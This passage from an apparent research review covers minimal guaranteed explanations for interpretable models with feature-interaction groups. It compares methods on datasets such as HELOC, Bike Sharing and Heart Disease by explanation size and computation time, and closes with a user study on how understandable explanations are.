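| California Housing (8) | 15.7, 16.9, 15.8 | 50, 10, 10 |
| Diabetes (8) | 8.8, 11.6, 9.7 | 69, 79, 59 |
| Breast Cancer (30) | 1.6, 2.4, 1.7 | 46, 172, 166 |

On HELOC, the smallest explanations averaged between four and five features, compared with 12 to 14 for greedy search. But greedy search took about 50 minutes per case, close to the one-hour limit, so many runs probably stopped before they had tried to drop every feature. Where greedy search was quick, as on California Housing, its explanations were almost as short as the smallest ones.

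Another comparison on the Adult data supports the same conclusion. With a component for every pair and the stricter guarantee, Refaeli and colleagues' method needed 25.7% of the features, while greedy search in a fixed order needed 45.2%. VeriX+, a faster search that also guarantees only an irreducible explanation, needed 25.5% on the roughly three quarters of cases it solved. The main advantage of Refaeli and colleagues' method over VeriX+ was speed, with a median time of 18 seconds compared with 332.

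The stricter guarantee lengthens explanations somewhat. On California Housing, explanations averaged 1.57 features under the stricter guarantee, compared with a true minimum of 1.26 found by trying all subsets in order of size. On Diabetes, the averages were 0.82 and 0.62. The exhaustive search solved none of the 200 German Credit cases in time.

An explanation can also be short because the features were allowed to vary only over a narrow range. On the Breast Cancer data, the average explanation contains 1.6% of the 30 features, or about half a feature, so at least half of the explanations are empty. An explanation is empty when no allowed change can flip the prediction, so it doesn't identify the features the model relied on. When Refaeli and colleagues let the continuous features in the Heart Disease data vary over their full range, the average explanation under the stricter guarantee grew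 from 29% to 61% of the features, or from about four to eight.

### How cost grows with order and group size

Explanations take much longer to compute with even small groups than with single features. On Heart Disease, explaining a case took one second with an additive model and 183 seconds with small groups, although both models were equally accurate. On California Housing, the time rose from 6 to 50 seconds and accuracy from 86.2% to 87.8%. Explanations from the grouped models were shorter than the additive model's on COMPAS and Heart Disease, longer on Bike Sharing, and very slightly longer on California Housing.

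Refaeli and colleagues also raised the interaction order on Bike Sharing, and allowed larger groups at each step:

| Order | Largest group allowed | Accuracy | Average explanation | Average time | Cases solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 features | 0.9163 | 2.82 features | 243 s | Nearly all |
| 3 | 5 features | 0.9180 | 2.90 features | 914 s | Nearly all |
| 4 | 6 features | 0.9295 | 3.37 features | 3,501 s | 31.8% |

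The gain at order 3 is about six of the 3,476 test cases, so it could easily be due to chance. The gain at order 4 is larger, about 40 more cases, but the algorithm found a usable explanation for fewer than a third of the cases within an hour. The averages in the last row cover only those cases, which were probably the easier ones. Going from four features to six raises the number of subsets per group about fourfold, from 15 to 63, but the average time rose more than fourteenfold. Harder queries probably account for much of the remaining increase.

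### Whether groups stay small in practice

Refaeli and colleagues limited the group sizes when they built the models for these experiments. They set no limit for the models they built from interactions detected in the Diabetes and Heart Disease data, but the largest groups there had only three or four features. The algorithm solved each case in about a minute, and the explanations averaged 8.4% and 16.5% of the features.

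This evidence is encouraging but limited. Each dataset had too few features to form a very large group, and the models may have left out some interactions.

Common software settings produce larger groups. InterpretML's *Hyperparameters* lists the defaults for explainable boosting machines as three pairs per feature for classification and five for regression. If no group has more than s features, n features can form at most n(s − 1)/2 pairs within groups. Three pairs per feature therefore require a group of at least seven features, and five pairs require one of at least 11. The largest group is this small only if the model includes every possible pair within each group. The same page suggests fitting more interactions than the user wants and then dropping the less important ones, which could split large groups.

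Some data may need large groups whatever the settings. Enouen and Liu saw signs of interactions among more than five features in their song and particle-collision data. Any disjoint group that captured such an interaction would have at least six features, the size at which most Bike Sharing cases became too hard.

### Short explanations and understanding

Guaranteed explanations can be too long for people to take in, as *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022) points out, so shortening them is worthwhile. But a reader can still fail to understand the prediction from a short list.

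Refaeli and colleagues describe a patient for whom the model predicts no heart disease. Their method explains the prediction with five features: chest pain type, resting ECG, angina during exercise, the slope of one part of the ECG, and thalassemia status. Greedy search needs eight. They report that no explanation with four or fewer features exists, but the model's components overlapped and the explanation had to meet the stricter guarantee, so a shorter ordinary explanation is still possible.

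The five features guarantee the prediction within the stated range, but a doctor still needs the plots of the components to see the direction and size of each effect and which features act together. The smallest explanation also may not be unique. If two features can each lower a score of 3 by 2, fixing either one is enough, so the algorithm may report age for one patient and blood pressure for another, with no medical reason for the difference.

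An experiment with 99 people suggests that shortening an explanation and making it understandable are partly separate tasks. Saribatur, Langer and Schmid (2026), in *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations*, showed participants examples of flowers, mushrooms and cacti, with rules explaining how to classify them. Each participant saw either the full rules, rules without the irrelevant details, rules that combined interchangeable details (such as "water or mud" for a plant's habitat), or rules with both changes. Participants then classified new examples without help.

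Combining details made people significantly more accurate than the full rules did, but removing details alone did not. People who saw rules with both changes also answered faster than those who saw the full rules or only the combined details. The overall effect on accuracy was barely significant (p = 0.049), and only 15 people saw rules with details removed but not combined, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit from removal alone. The rules were also much simpler than a neural model with 20 features.
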